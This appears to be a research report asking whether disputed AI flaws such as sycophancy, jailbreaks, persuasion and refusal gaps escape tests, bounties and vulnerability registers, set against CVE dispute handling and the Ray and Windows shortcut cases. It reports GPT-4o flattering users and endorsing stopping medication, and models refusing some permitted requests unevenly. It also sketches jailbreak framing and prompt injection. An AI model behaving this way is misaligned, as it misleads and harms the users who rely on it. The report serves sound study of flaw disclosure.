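# Do disputed AI flaws go unmeasured? Sycophancy, jailbreaks, persuasion and refusals in evaluations, bug bounties and vulnerability databases

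## What counts as a flaw, and what counts as measuring one?

Companies that build AI models, and outsiders who study them, deal with faults by running tests, paying people who report problems, and listing known problems in public registers. They borrowed much of this from software security, where it is usually clear what counts as a fault: if a stranger can read your files, something is broken. Faults in a chatbot's behavior are harder to identify. People disagree about whether a model is defective when it flatters its users, gives way to a clever prompt, is too persuasive, or refuses one request and grants a nearly identical one. That disagreement might keep the behavior out of the tests, payments and registers, or it might matter little, and a more ordinary reason, such as cost, might explain what gets left out.

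On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Within the week, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this his favorite example of the model's new flattery. Suppose the plan had been merely bad and the user had left pleased. To whom could a critic of the exchange complain?

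Users can easily record their own verdict on an answer with the thumbs-up button. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals used in training, and such clicks can favor agreeable answers.

The critic can report to more places, but probably with less success. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting problems with AI systems. Four of them take only vulnerabilities: the programs of Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's program on the platform Bugcrowd, and CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's separate form for reporting content takes safety incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, accepts one of the widest ranges of reports, but its editors look for harm. The *Editorial and Research Guide for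 the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) normally excludes general criticism of a product, and it classes a wrong answer that nobody relied on as an "issue" or a plain product error. If the user had spent the $30,000, an editor could open an incident. Other registers may use different criteria, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

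There may yet be a better place to record complaints about sycophancy. In December 2025, a group of US attorneys general (2025) wrote to thirteen AI companies with many requests, including that they count these complaints and publish the totals.

### Four behaviors

The business plan is a case of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than is warranted. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists a more serious report from the same update, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. The case for calling sycophancy a defect rests on its effects on people. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that even brief exchanges with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict left people more certain that they were right and less willing to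 resolve it. They also trusted the model more, so measuring their satisfaction would not have revealed the harm.

Some people want the affirmation, though. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, read Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025 and found users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who sought it out. They argue against designing sycophancy out altogether. (Their material also includes someone building a startup who fed ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas and got support for every one.)

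A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses to give instructions for making a poison may give them when the user asks for a scene in a novel. If a developer says its model won't help with such things, and a paragraph of role-play gets it to help, the product does not do what the developer says it does. But a lot of what jailbreaks extract is harmless or easy to find with a search. OpenAI (2026) reasoned roughly this way when it opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It put jailbreaks out of scope, and gave as examples those that make a model rude or return information that any search engine would find.

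*Persuasion* means changing what people believe or do, as when a voter asks a chatbot about a ballot measure and then decides to vote differently. It is hard to call this a defect in itself. Teachers, doctors and advertisers all persuade, people ask models for help persuading others, and a model that changes minds with good reasons is arguably working well. The worry is that models could influence many people, and do so in ways that bypass their judgment. The attorneys general raised a similar concern when they classed sycophantic and delusional outputs as "dark patterns", manipulative designs that "subvert or impair people's autonomy".

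*Refusal gaps* are mismatches between what a model refuses and what some party thinks it should refuse. A model might answer a medical question in English but decline the same question in Swahili, or joke about one religion but not another. The affected users get a worse product and may never find out, which is a decent reason to call the gap a defect. But uneven refusals can also come from a rule applied equally to everyone. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a model may struggle to be politically unbiased if one political group breaks some other policy far more often than another.

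### What people are disagreeing about

Arguments over these behaviors often mix disagreements that need different remedies. Some are factual disputes about whether a model does something and how often. Cattell and colleagues stress that machine-learning systems routinely make mistakes, so a single bad output proves little. A spam filter isn't broken just because it missed one email. Similarly, a dozen screenshots offered as evidence of political bias may only show how someone picked them. More and better data can settle this kind of dispute.

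Data won't settle a dispute about whether a behavior is wrong. Some LGBTQ+ participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) complained that chatbots were "pandering" or acted like a "yes man". Others valued the same agreeableness, often because they had no comparable support from people. A behavior is a *disputed flaw* when people agree that it occurs but disagree about whether it is a defect.

People can also agree that a behavior occurs and is bad, but disagree about who should fix it. Perhaps the user should have known better than to stake $30,000 on a chatbot's word. Perhaps a business built a startup adviser on another company's model and forgot to tell it to criticize. The attorneys general held the company responsible for monitoring and correcting harmful outputs, even after release, and OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting its users' feedback correctly. Responsibility is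 less clear when a developer releases a model for other firms to refine and build into their own systems. Cattell and colleagues give Mistral's base model as an example.

In practice, the factual question is hard to separate from the question of the standard, because counting sycophantic answers requires first deciding how much agreement a case warrants. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists different things researchers have counted: agreement with false claims, endorsement of what a user did in a personal quarrel, support for the user's existing politics, and failure to question how the user framed the problem. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and two people citing different tests would then seem to disagree about the facts.

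### Vulnerabilities and flaws

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program assigns identifiers to publicly known software vulnerabilities so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). The definition also covers conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Under two further rules, behavior with no security impact should not count, and the ability to get around an inherently imperfect defense normally should not either.

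Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee thought this kind of definition was too narrow. The version they quoted in 2024 had only the first half, and they observed that many serious reports of bias would not fit it. They proposed the wider term *flaw* for any unexpected model behavior that falls outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent is the developer's stated purpose, with numbers where possible. In one of their examples, a developer promises that its image generator will depict professions at US demographic rates. Scope sets the boundaries, and lets a developer list known problems that it does not plan to fix, or cannot fix, within the next year.

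Applied to the four behaviors, the two definitions come out roughly like this:

| Behavior | A vulnerability? (CVE Program) | A flaw? (Cattell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | No, unless it has a security impact | Yes, if the developer's stated intent excludes it |
| Jailbreak | Arguable: are the model's refusals a security policy, or an inherently imperfect defense? | Yes, if the developer promises refusals; no, if it releases the model as unprotected |
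| Persuasion | No, unless it has a security impact | Only if the developer has stated a limit |
| Refusal gap | No, in the ordinary case | Yes, if the developer promises even treatment |

The right-hand column is awkward because the developer writes the document against which others judge its model. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so the answer about the business plan was a flaw on OpenAI's own terms. A developer whose documents didn't discourage sycophancy could have released the same model with no flaw to report.

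Cattell and colleagues saw the problem. They proposed an independent panel to hear appeals and a "common use" clause, which brings a widespread use into scope even if the developer never planned for it. That clause could have mattered here, because OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Longpre and colleagues loosen the tie to the developer's documents further by also counting breaches of implicit policies on safety and other undesirable effects as flaws. Their definition covers more cases but leaves more room for dispute about what qualifies.

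### Who decides what gets in

An *evaluation* is a repeatable test of a model's abilities or behavior. Before the April update, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and held a small trial with real users. Its experts also tried the model in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". No test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts felt that the model was slightly off, but the trial users liked it, and OpenAI launched it. OpenAI chose the tests. Outsiders can write their own for any model they can query, but they can't delay a launch over the results.

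A *system card* is the report that a lab publishes with a model, including results of safety tests. The lab decides what goes into it and can only report tests that were run. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches. It expected the April change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively.

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders to report problems within a scope set by the company running it. OpenAI's safety bounty includes prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a model reads make it act against its user, if the attack works at least half the time. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI considers payment case by case if there is a direct path to user harm and a discrete set of steps to fix the flaw. The critic of the business plan would struggle to meet either condition. Flattery harms users through their later decisions, and OpenAI suspected that the April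 problem came from several changes that had each looked fine alone, although rolling back the whole update did fix it.

A *vulnerability database* collects entries on known weaknesses. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization allowed to assign CVE identifiers, decides whether to add an entry to the CVE List. The CNA whose remit fits best gets the first chance to decide. That CNA is often the product's own supplier, but others can dispute its decision. The AI Incident Database collects harmful events rather than weaknesses, and its editors decide what to include.

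So a developer that doubts whether some behavior is a defect has a say over its own tests, system card and bounty, and quite possibly over the CVE entry. Its doubt could plausibly affect how the behavior is handled, but that effect is hard to isolate because the developer also has money and reputation at stake.

### Measured, recorded, rewarded

A behavior counts as *measured* once a repeatable test has estimated how often or how strongly it occurs. It counts as *recorded* once it has an entry in a public register such as the CVE List, and as *rewarded* if a developer pays outsiders who report it. A behavior can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) provides a benchmark for jailbreaks, yet OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes them. In a private program, OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety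 challenge. Even within one company, research on a behavior may not inform release decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI had research under way on models that mirror their users and on emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its process for deciding on releases.

The claim to test is that, other things being equal, disagreement over whether a behavior is a defect makes that behavior less likely to be tested, entered in a vulnerability database or covered by a bounty.

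There is some reason to doubt that disputed flaws go unmeasured. Disagreement over a behavior can prompt people to measure it, and researchers have run experiments on sycophancy while users still disagree about whether they like it. Nor does a settled standard guarantee a test, as the sentence in the Model Spec that OpenAI did not enforce shows. Disagreement seems more likely to affect vulnerability databases and bug bounties, because a CNA or a bounty team has to decide whether a report counts, whereas a tester can publish a rate and let others judge it. The claim would fail if disputed behaviors had as many tests, database entries and payments as undisputed ones that are similarly severe and cost about as much to test. It would also be weakened if the gaps closed when testing got cheaper or incentives changed, even though people still disagreed as much.

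## How does the CVE system decide disputed cases?

People argued about what belonged on the CVE List before the list launched. The program has since had more than 25 years to work out how to handle cases where one side sees a vulnerability and the other sees a product working as designed, so it is a good place to look for the effects of disagreement.

### Why the name includes "exposures"

The CVE list was created because organizations used several security tools, each with its own database of weaknesses, and could not easily tell when two tools had found the same one. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) describes one weakness in a file-sharing system that had three names in three sources. In January of that year, *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) had proposed a remedy called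 the Common Vulnerability Enumeration. Both papers' authors worked at MITRE, a nonprofit with government clients.

The CVE program's Editorial Board couldn't agree on a rule for what belonged on its shared list. A recurring example was finger, a service that let people look up who had an account on a computer. Finger worked as designed, but it also gave account names to anyone who wanted to start guessing passwords, so some organizations banned it while others saw no problem.

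The CVE Program's *IMPORTANT* (1999), an August email from Mann and Christey to the Board, described two positions on what "vulnerability" should mean. Some people reserved the word for specific flaws that directly let an attacker compromise a system. Gene Spafford, a computer security researcher at Purdue, worried that looser usage would ruin the word, as had happened to "hacker". Others wanted it to cover anything that violated a reasonable security policy. Because reasonable policies differ between organizations, that definition would include the finger service. Mann and Christey suggested calling this second kind of problem an "exposure" and putting both words in CVE's name. They also wanted to postpone deciding how to label entries as one or the other, because the Board had 300 entries to approve before the launch.

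According to the CVE Program's *Gene Spafford has left the CVE Editorial Board* (2016), Spafford and others had objected to the original name because the draft list already included configuration data and other items that were not vulnerabilities. The new name therefore partly reflected what was already on the list.

The Board adopted the new terms that month. In its published decision, the CVE Program conceded that no definition of a vulnerability would satisfy the whole community. It defined a "universal vulnerability" as a problem that would count as a vulnerability under every common security policy that tries to limit attackers. One example was a bug that lets an attacker run commands as another user. An exposure was a problem under only some reasonable policies. Both could go on the list.

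In this case, disagreement over a definition made the list broader. The founders excluded things largely for practical reasons. Baker and colleagues judged many configuration problems impossible or impractical to list individually, since there were dozens if not hundreds of well-known default accounts without passwords. They also credited the project's progress to its narrow scope, because an entry was just a name and a description, with no categories to dispute.

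### A report reaches the supplier

The current rules are more detailed. For example, a researcher might find a flaw in a video doorbell that lets anyone who once had a link to the camera keep watching, even after the owner changes the password. The maker might reply that shared links are supposed to work that way, while the researcher still wants a CVE identifier.

Under the CVE Program's rules in force since August 25, 2026, a CNA with the "right of first refusal" gets the first chance to decide. If the doorbell maker is a CNA, it probably has this right. If it isn't, the researcher can go to a CNA of last resort, which covers products that no other CNA covers. MITRE runs one of these. It prefers that the supplier make the request, but will accept a request from the discoverer if the supplier is unwilling (MITRE, 2026).

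What happens after a refusal depends on whether the problem is public:

| The maker's response | Problem already public | Problem not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not a vulnerability" | A Root decides whether it is one | The researcher must start a dispute |
| "It is one, but we won't assign an identifier" | A Root decides whether it is one | The researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to assign, or assign directly if the researcher is a CNA with the right scope |
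| No reply within 72 hours | A Root decides whether it is one | No specific route; CNAs must reply "in a timely manner" |

A Root is an organization that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability in a public case, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. The same process applies if the maker announces in advance that it won't assign one.

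Some CNAs have what MITRE calls a "bug bar" and assign identifiers only above a certain level of risk. If the problem is still private, a researcher can get around a maker who calls it trivial more easily than one who calls it a feature, because the first has admitted that a vulnerability exists. The program clarified in the August revision that the two sides don't need to go through a dispute when they agree on that.

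The doorbell researcher has no such admission and may be tempted to publish. Publication would move the decision from the maker to a Root, but it would also tell strangers how to watch people's front doors and might break the terms under which the researcher reported the problem. A new rule addresses part of this by requiring CNAs to offer a way to request identifiers without terms that restrict assigning them or publishing records. A CNA that fails to do so effectively gives up its right of first refusal.

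### Unequal treatment

Under the CVE rules, if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. (In these documents, "should" is a recommendation and "must" is an obligation.) The rules have no similar recommendation for a reporter's judgment. The difference is fairly reasonable, because suppliers usually know their own code best and have little to gain by inventing faults in it.

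Suppliers don't get the same deference when they deny a vulnerability. No rule requires other CNAs to accept a supplier's claim that the doorbell isn't vulnerable. In practice, though, the researcher is left to start a dispute, and no identifier is assigned unless someone does.

The time limits may not help much either. In January 2026, the CVE Board (2026) discussed a case in which a supplier that was also a CNA initially saw no vulnerability in its product. The Board's minutes record a clarification that the 72-hour expectation for assigning an identifier should start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. On that reading, the limit applies only after the disputed question has been settled. The current rule on public cases also gives the supplier 72 hours to respond, but doesn't specify when that period starts.

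The reporter's side won that case. A second CNA took up the dispute with MITRE, which oversees Roots and runs its CNA of last resort, on the researcher's behalf. The second CNA eventually published the record. A researcher working alone would presumably have found this harder.

### Taking a dispute upward

The rules tell the parties to try to settle things among themselves before starting the formal procedure, which the program sets out in a separate policy. The first version, from the CVE Program (2022), had these steps:

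1. The disputing party sends its reasons, ideally with evidence, to the CNA responsible for the product.
2. The CNA acknowledges the dispute within three business days.
3. It decides within another five, or explains that it needs longer. An extension beyond 15 business days lets the disputing party go to the Root.
4. A party that doesn't accept the outcome can take the case to the Root, then to a Top-Level Root (which oversees Roots).
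5. The Council of Roots can take the case last. Its decision is final, and so is a decision not to get involved.

The organization complained about was thus the first to judge the complaint. The 2022 policy also seems to have been written mainly for published records. It defined a dispute as a disagreement over a record's accuracy or completeness, or over whether the underlying vulnerability was valid. The doorbell researcher has no record to dispute yet. But the current rules also apply the dispute policy to disagreements about whether to assign an identifier.

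The program replaced that version in July 2025. In *CVE Announce* (2025), the CVE Program acknowledged that many people had found the process complex and often like a "black box", and it promised clearer guidelines. In July 2024, the CVE Board (2024) noted that the body at the top, the Council of Roots, was functioning without a charter and perhaps without the Board's approval.

If the researcher wins, MITRE, as CNA of last resort, can assign an identifier within the maker's scope. But it handles the case as an ordinary request and ranks it among the others waiting, giving priority to vulnerabilities that it can identify cost-effectively and whose inclusion best serves the public. The researcher may therefore still have to wait because of cost.

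### When the CNA can't decide

If a CNA makes a reasonable effort and still can't reach a clear decision, the rules recommend that it "err on the side of assignment". The stated purpose is to let people identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about the issue then develops, the program must consider whether and how to update its rules.

The CVE program can assign an identifier before people agree about a report, and they may never agree. The identifier gives them a common name for what they are arguing about. If the program applied this approach to every contested report, disagreement would rarely keep one off the list.

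But the recommendation covers a CNA's own doubt, not its disagreements with others. The doorbell maker thinks its links work properly, so it can refuse to assign an identifier without ever reaching the rule about unclear cases. A less certain maker with the same product should assign one. The rule therefore helps most with unfamiliar problems that nobody has a settled view on, and least when the supplier has already decided that the behavior is intended.

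The duty to update the rules is also limited. The program has to consider a change but doesn't have to make one, and it can't apply a change to existing assignments and records. Still, some kinds of problem seem to have gained acceptance as vulnerabilities over the years. Configuration problems troubled the founders in 1999. CNAs should now treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, although the rules include a warning that these decisions may be disputed more than others.

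Recording vulnerabilities that are still in doubt leaves room for many bad reports. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a growing volume of unconfirmed or low-quality reports, some produced with AI tools. According to the minutes, CVE "remains attestation based", meaning roughly that it relies on people vouching for a vulnerability. The Board considered encouraging stronger evidence where practical. It also considered marking how well someone had validated a report separately from whether anyone disputed it, which seems sensible, since people can reproduce a behavior and still disagree about whether it's a defect.

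### Disputed and rejected

According to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, every record is in one of three states: reserved, published or rejected. "Disputed" is a tag, so a published record can stay on the list while it is disputed. The tag can be temporary or indefinite. The CNA must add an explanation, and program members who display the record must show both the tag and the explanation.

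A rejected record is no longer a valid CVE entry. A CNA may reject a record because it concludes that no vulnerability exists, because the record is a duplicate, or because it has the wrong identifier. It must also explain why it rejects a published record.

Under the 2022 policy, the "disputed" tag applied when a dispute was valid but the CNA wouldn't change the record. A CNA of last resort added the tag once the parties had exhausted their appeals. Occasionally a record had the tag from the start, because people agreed that a bug existed but disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. Those bugs received CVE records even though the disagreement was nearly the same as in a dispute over an AI model's flaw.

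The idea of noting a dispute in the record itself is older than the policy. On a CVE Program (2017) mailing list, Art Manion, now a member of the CVE Board, named two kinds of dispute that are hard to resolve: whether something is "not a vulnerability", and whether to split or merge entries. He suggested flagging any disputed entry and adding a short note on what the dispute was about.

Some disputes are never resolved, and the CVE Board (2025) discussed these permanently disputed records at a meeting on October 1. One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make the final decision. Others preferred to keep both views on the record and let users decide what to do based on how they use the product. The second approach suits the doorbell case, because old links might not matter to a shop that shares its camera with the public but would matter to someone hiding from a former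 partner.

### How many records are disputed?

There are very few. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who then worked at the security company runZero, counted them on January 7, 2026, and published the results in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). The years below come from the CVE identifiers, and the percentages are calculated from his counts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
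| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Disputed at the time of the count | 126 | 105 | 120 |
| Disputed, as a share of all records | 0.41% | 0.27% | 0.30% |
| Rejected after a dispute | 17 | 82 | 18 |
| Rejected after publication, with no dispute tag | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| Rejected before publication | 517 | 547 | 1,545 |

Adding the records that CNAs rejected after a dispute raises the shares to 0.46%, 0.48% and 0.34%. The 2025 share may still rise, because the 2025 records had been open to challenge for a year at most.

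Beardsley concluded that the tag doesn't mean a record will be rejected. That fits the records from 2023 and 2025, since about seven in eight of those that had ever had the tag were still on the list. It fits 2024 less well, because CNAs had rejected 82 of that year's 187 tagged records, or 44%. Beardsley noticed that 2024 was unusual but didn't explain why.

He offered three explanations for why disputes are so rare, one of them as a joke. The process might be so tedious that only very annoyed people bother, CNAs might be conspiring to suppress disputes before they reach published records, or most records might be basically fine.

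The first explanation has some support. The program itself relayed the "black box" complaint, and Board members agreed in January 2026 that handling cases through email threads across several organizations was inefficient and made participation more burdensome.

The CVE system's ordinary rules could produce a low rate of disputes without any conspiracy. Many CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are suppliers that publish records about their own products. A supplier that doesn't believe a report can decline to create a record, so it is unlikely to publish one and then dispute it. The count of disputes would then miss the cases most likely to cause an argument. A low rate could therefore mean that nearly everyone agreed, or that suppliers turned away most of the contested reports at the start.

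The tags are an imperfect measure of disagreement, even among published records. Under the 2022 procedure, a CNA that accepted a complaint could correct the record, leaving no tag. Conversely, some tags mark disputes about missing or inaccurate details rather than about whether a vulnerability exists.

Many refusals wouldn't appear in the row for records that CNAs rejected before publication either, because a supplier that turns down a request at the outset never needs to reserve an identifier. The number in that row jumped in 2025. Beardsley attributes most of these records to housekeeping, such as a CNA reserving an identifier and then finding that the bug was a duplicate or wasn't a bug. Some of the findings that a report wasn't a bug could have been contested.

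MITRE finds that disputes over published records are more common than disputes at the earlier stage, when people are deciding whether a vulnerability exists. This is slight evidence that the hidden group is small, but it covers only people who disputed, so it can't distinguish researchers who gave up after a refusal from those who were persuaded.

A count of the reports that CNAs turned down as "not a vulnerability" would help to separate these explanations, but the rules don't require CNAs to publish one. CNAs must give public reasons when they tag or reject a published record, but they can keep a refusal to create a record private. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, promises in its *CNA Rules* (2025) to give a reason to anyone whose request it can't fulfill, but this doesn't show anyone else how often it turns requests down.

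## What happened to software flaws that vendors disputed?

Counting disputed records doesn't show what happened to the people running the software, but three cases give some idea. In two, attackers exploited behavior the vendor had declined to fix. In the third, the developer had good reason to say there was nothing to attack. Security companies publicized the first two because attacks were already under way, and the third is well known because the developer complained loudly. Cases picked this way can't give a rate of harm, but they can show where a disputed report gets lost, and that a flaw can be on the CVE List while the tools that read the list skip it.

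### Ray: running code for whoever asks

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. Users send it a "job", which can be any program, and Ray runs it. In 2023, Ray didn't check who was sending the job, so anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard over the network could run any program on the cluster.

The security company Bishop Fox reported missing authentication in Ray. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) has been on the CVE List since November 28, 2023, with the disputed tag and a note giving the vendor's position that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

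Two days later, the vendor, Anyscale, said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of five reported bugs but did not consider the fifth, the missing authentication, a vulnerability "or even a bug". Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run code that people send it, so a person who can already reach the cluster gains no new power by sending some, and that the surrounding network should provide the protection. It also feared that a login step would give users false confidence. Still, it granted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later as a feature.

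This argument is reasonable if users keep strangers out, but many didn't, and Ray's own materials may have contributed. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, published in March 2024, pointed to an official deployment guide that encouraged people to open the dashboard on all of a machine's network interfaces.

Oligo, which sells tools for protecting running software, found thousands of Ray servers that attackers had taken over. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the servers and stole password hashes. The servers also held database credentials and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Stripe. The earliest trace of an attack dates from September 5, 2023, 12 weeks before the CVE record appeared. So the record's "disputed" tag can't have caused the first attacks, though it may have helped the attacks continue.

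#### What the tag did to scanners

Many development teams rely on dependency scanners, which list the packages a project uses and look each one up in a vulnerability database. According to Oligo, many scanners ignored disputed CVEs. Oligo didn't count these scanners, but it couldn't find the Ray flaw in one important source, Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV).

The following year, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh (2025) reported in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* that this happened because OSV had been treating every disputed CVE as withdrawn when it imported records from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's database built on the CVE List. The developer who wrote the import code told him that the aim was to limit false alarms, but also acknowledged a mix-up between "disputed" and "rejected". The code's documentation on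 pkg.go.dev supports this account, describing a function that checks whether a CVE is disputed and returns a date that "can be used to set the Withdrawn field".

Because of that field, a scanner that queried OSV about Ray would not have found this flaw. Under the policy in OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a withdrawn entry stays in the database, and anyone who knows its number can look it up, but OSV leaves it out when a tool requests the vulnerabilities affecting a package. Leitschuh raised the problem with OSV's maintainers in August 2025. They agreed to keep disputed entries visible, and the change restored more than 500 of them. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is now a live entry, marked as disputed.

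GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, had a similar gap. Its advisory, which OSV republishes as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), also dates from November 28, 2023, but GitHub didn't review it until September 30, 2025. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot alerts*, only reviewed advisories trigger its automatic warnings to developers. Those warnings therefore left out the Ray flaw for 22 months. Leitschuh considered this the same problem as OSV's and submitted a correction, but GitHub may have had other reasons for not reviewing the advisory sooner.

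Other tools did cover the flaw. The security company VulnCheck added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2024, and Pentest-Tools offers a network scan for it in *Anyscale Ray*. A GitLab customer had the opposite complaint about a scanner, which was reporting disputed CVEs without marking them as disputed. GitLab's *Indicate on the Vulnerability page if a vulnerability has been disputed* records the customer's request for a label.

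CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known list of exploited vulnerabilities, which didn't include the Ray flaw as of October 2025. Leitschuh attributes this to CISA's practice of listing a vulnerability only when affected organizations have a clear action to take, and Anyscale had issued no patch. If so, the dispute mattered indirectly, because Anyscale saw nothing to patch. CISA did list a different Ray flaw, which Anyscale accepted and fixed, in August 2026, as Saglam (2026) explained on the company's behalf in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*.

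Companies that package Ray with other software had to decide what to tell their customers. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software images, gave different answers for two packages of the same AI program. Chainguard's *CGA-6v3r-ch3m-465f* lists one package as "not affected" and repeats Anyscale's position nearly word for word. *CGA-49f8-3xr9-jgmp* lists the other as "fix not planned" because Ray provides no authentication. A customer who filtered out packages marked "not affected" would have seen only the second.

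#### The second wave, and what Anyscale changed

By November 2025, the flaw was visible in both OSV and NVD, and attackers were still using it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), written for Oligo by Lumelsky and Elbaz, described a new campaign that might have been running since September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to spread their program to every machine in a cluster, then used captured clusters to search for more. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Attackers had not necessarily taken over these servers, and some were decoys set up to catch attackers.

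The new campaign suggests that better alerts would have solved only part of the problem, though it doesn't show that alerts were useless, because OSV had changed its policy only weeks earlier. When the first attacks came to light, there was no patched version to install, and the remedy was to close a port or put a firewall in front of it. Lumelsky and Elbaz partly conceded Anyscale's point, writing that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed".

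Anyscale first responded to the attacks with a tool for checking whether a cluster's ports were open, which it announced in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*. The company described the affected clusters as "misconfigured". Saglam (2025), *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced a built-in check that lets a cluster refuse any request without a shared secret. The check was added in version 2.52.0 on November 26, 2025. Anyscale described it as opt-out, but users had to switch it on, and they still had to in August 2026. According to Ray's documentation, the check is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59, with some exceptions, and for all clusters from version 2.61.

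The company did most of what its critics wanted without accepting that they were right about the flaw. The CVE Program didn't settle the matter either. On the day version 2.52.0 came out, VulnCheck issued a second identifier, for shipping Ray with the new check switched off. Within a week, it rejected the record at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) states that the assignment did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". It also conflicted with the first identifier. The vendor's view of its own product thus helped remove the second record but was not enough to remove the first, which remains published and disputed.

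| Ray | |
|---|---|
| Who denied the flaw, and why? | Anyscale: Ray is meant to run code sent to it, and users must keep strangers off the network |
| Was it recorded? | Yes, on November 28, 2023, with a disputed tag |
| Did tools look for it? | Some did; OSV hid it from package searches until fall 2025, and GitHub's alerts omitted it until September 30, 2025 |
| Did harm follow? | Yes, but the first known attack came before the record |

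### Windows shortcuts: a command nobody can see

A Windows shortcut is a file that opens something else, and it can include a command. Users can read the command in a box labeled "Target" in the file's properties. Attackers found they could pad the command with blank characters until the harmful part was out of sight. One example in 0patch's *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491* has 265 spaces between the names of two programs. The box looks empty, and scrolling through it doesn't reveal the second program.

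Peter Girnus and Aliakbar Zahravi of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty program that passes reports on to vendors, sent Microsoft a working demonstration of a Windows shortcut exploit. Microsoft refused to issue a security update, saying the flaw wasn't serious enough to meet its "bar for servicing". BornCity's *Windows shortcut exploit used by state hackers as a 0-day since 2017* dates the refusal to September 2024.

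BeyondMachines' *Windows shortcut exploit abused in active hacker and state-sponsored attack campaigns* lists Microsoft's reasons. Microsoft rated the problem as low severity. It said that its Defender product could detect and block the attacks, that its Smart App Control feature blocked malicious files from the internet, and that Windows already treated shortcuts as potentially dangerous. Anyscale had defended its design, but none of Microsoft's reasons was that the Target box should hide commands. Microsoft mostly argued that the danger was small and that other defenses covered it.

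This argument has some merit. The trick works only if the victim opens the file, and most people probably never look at the Target box, so fixing it would protect only the few who do. But attackers seem to have thought the padding was worth adding. According to HKCERT's *New Windows zero-day exploited by 11 state hacking groups since 2017*, Girnus and Zahravi found nearly a thousand shortcut files that used the trick, and traced its use to at least 11 state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.

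Some of these groups may have made little use of the flaw, since eight of them have only one file each in Trend Micro's *Samples exploiting ZDI-CAN-25373 by APTs*. But Trend Micro's *Targeted sectors in exploitation of ZDI-CAN-25373* includes military, energy and nuclear organizations, and government is the most common sector, with 13 of the 57 entries.

When the researchers went public in March 2025, the flaw had no CVE identifier, as Information Security Buzz noted. It had only Trend Micro's tracking number, ZDI-CAN-25373. Splunk's *ZDI-CAN-25373 Windows Shortcut Exploit Abused as Zero-Day* still gave customers material for detecting the attacks under that number, and Microsoft said that Defender already had detections. This was the reverse of the Ray case, in which the flaw was on the CVE List but important tools left it out.

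The difference is probably due largely to the kind of tool. A dependency scanner needs a database entry to flag a package as dangerous, but a tool that detects attacks needs only a description of what the attack looks like, and Trend Micro had plenty of samples.

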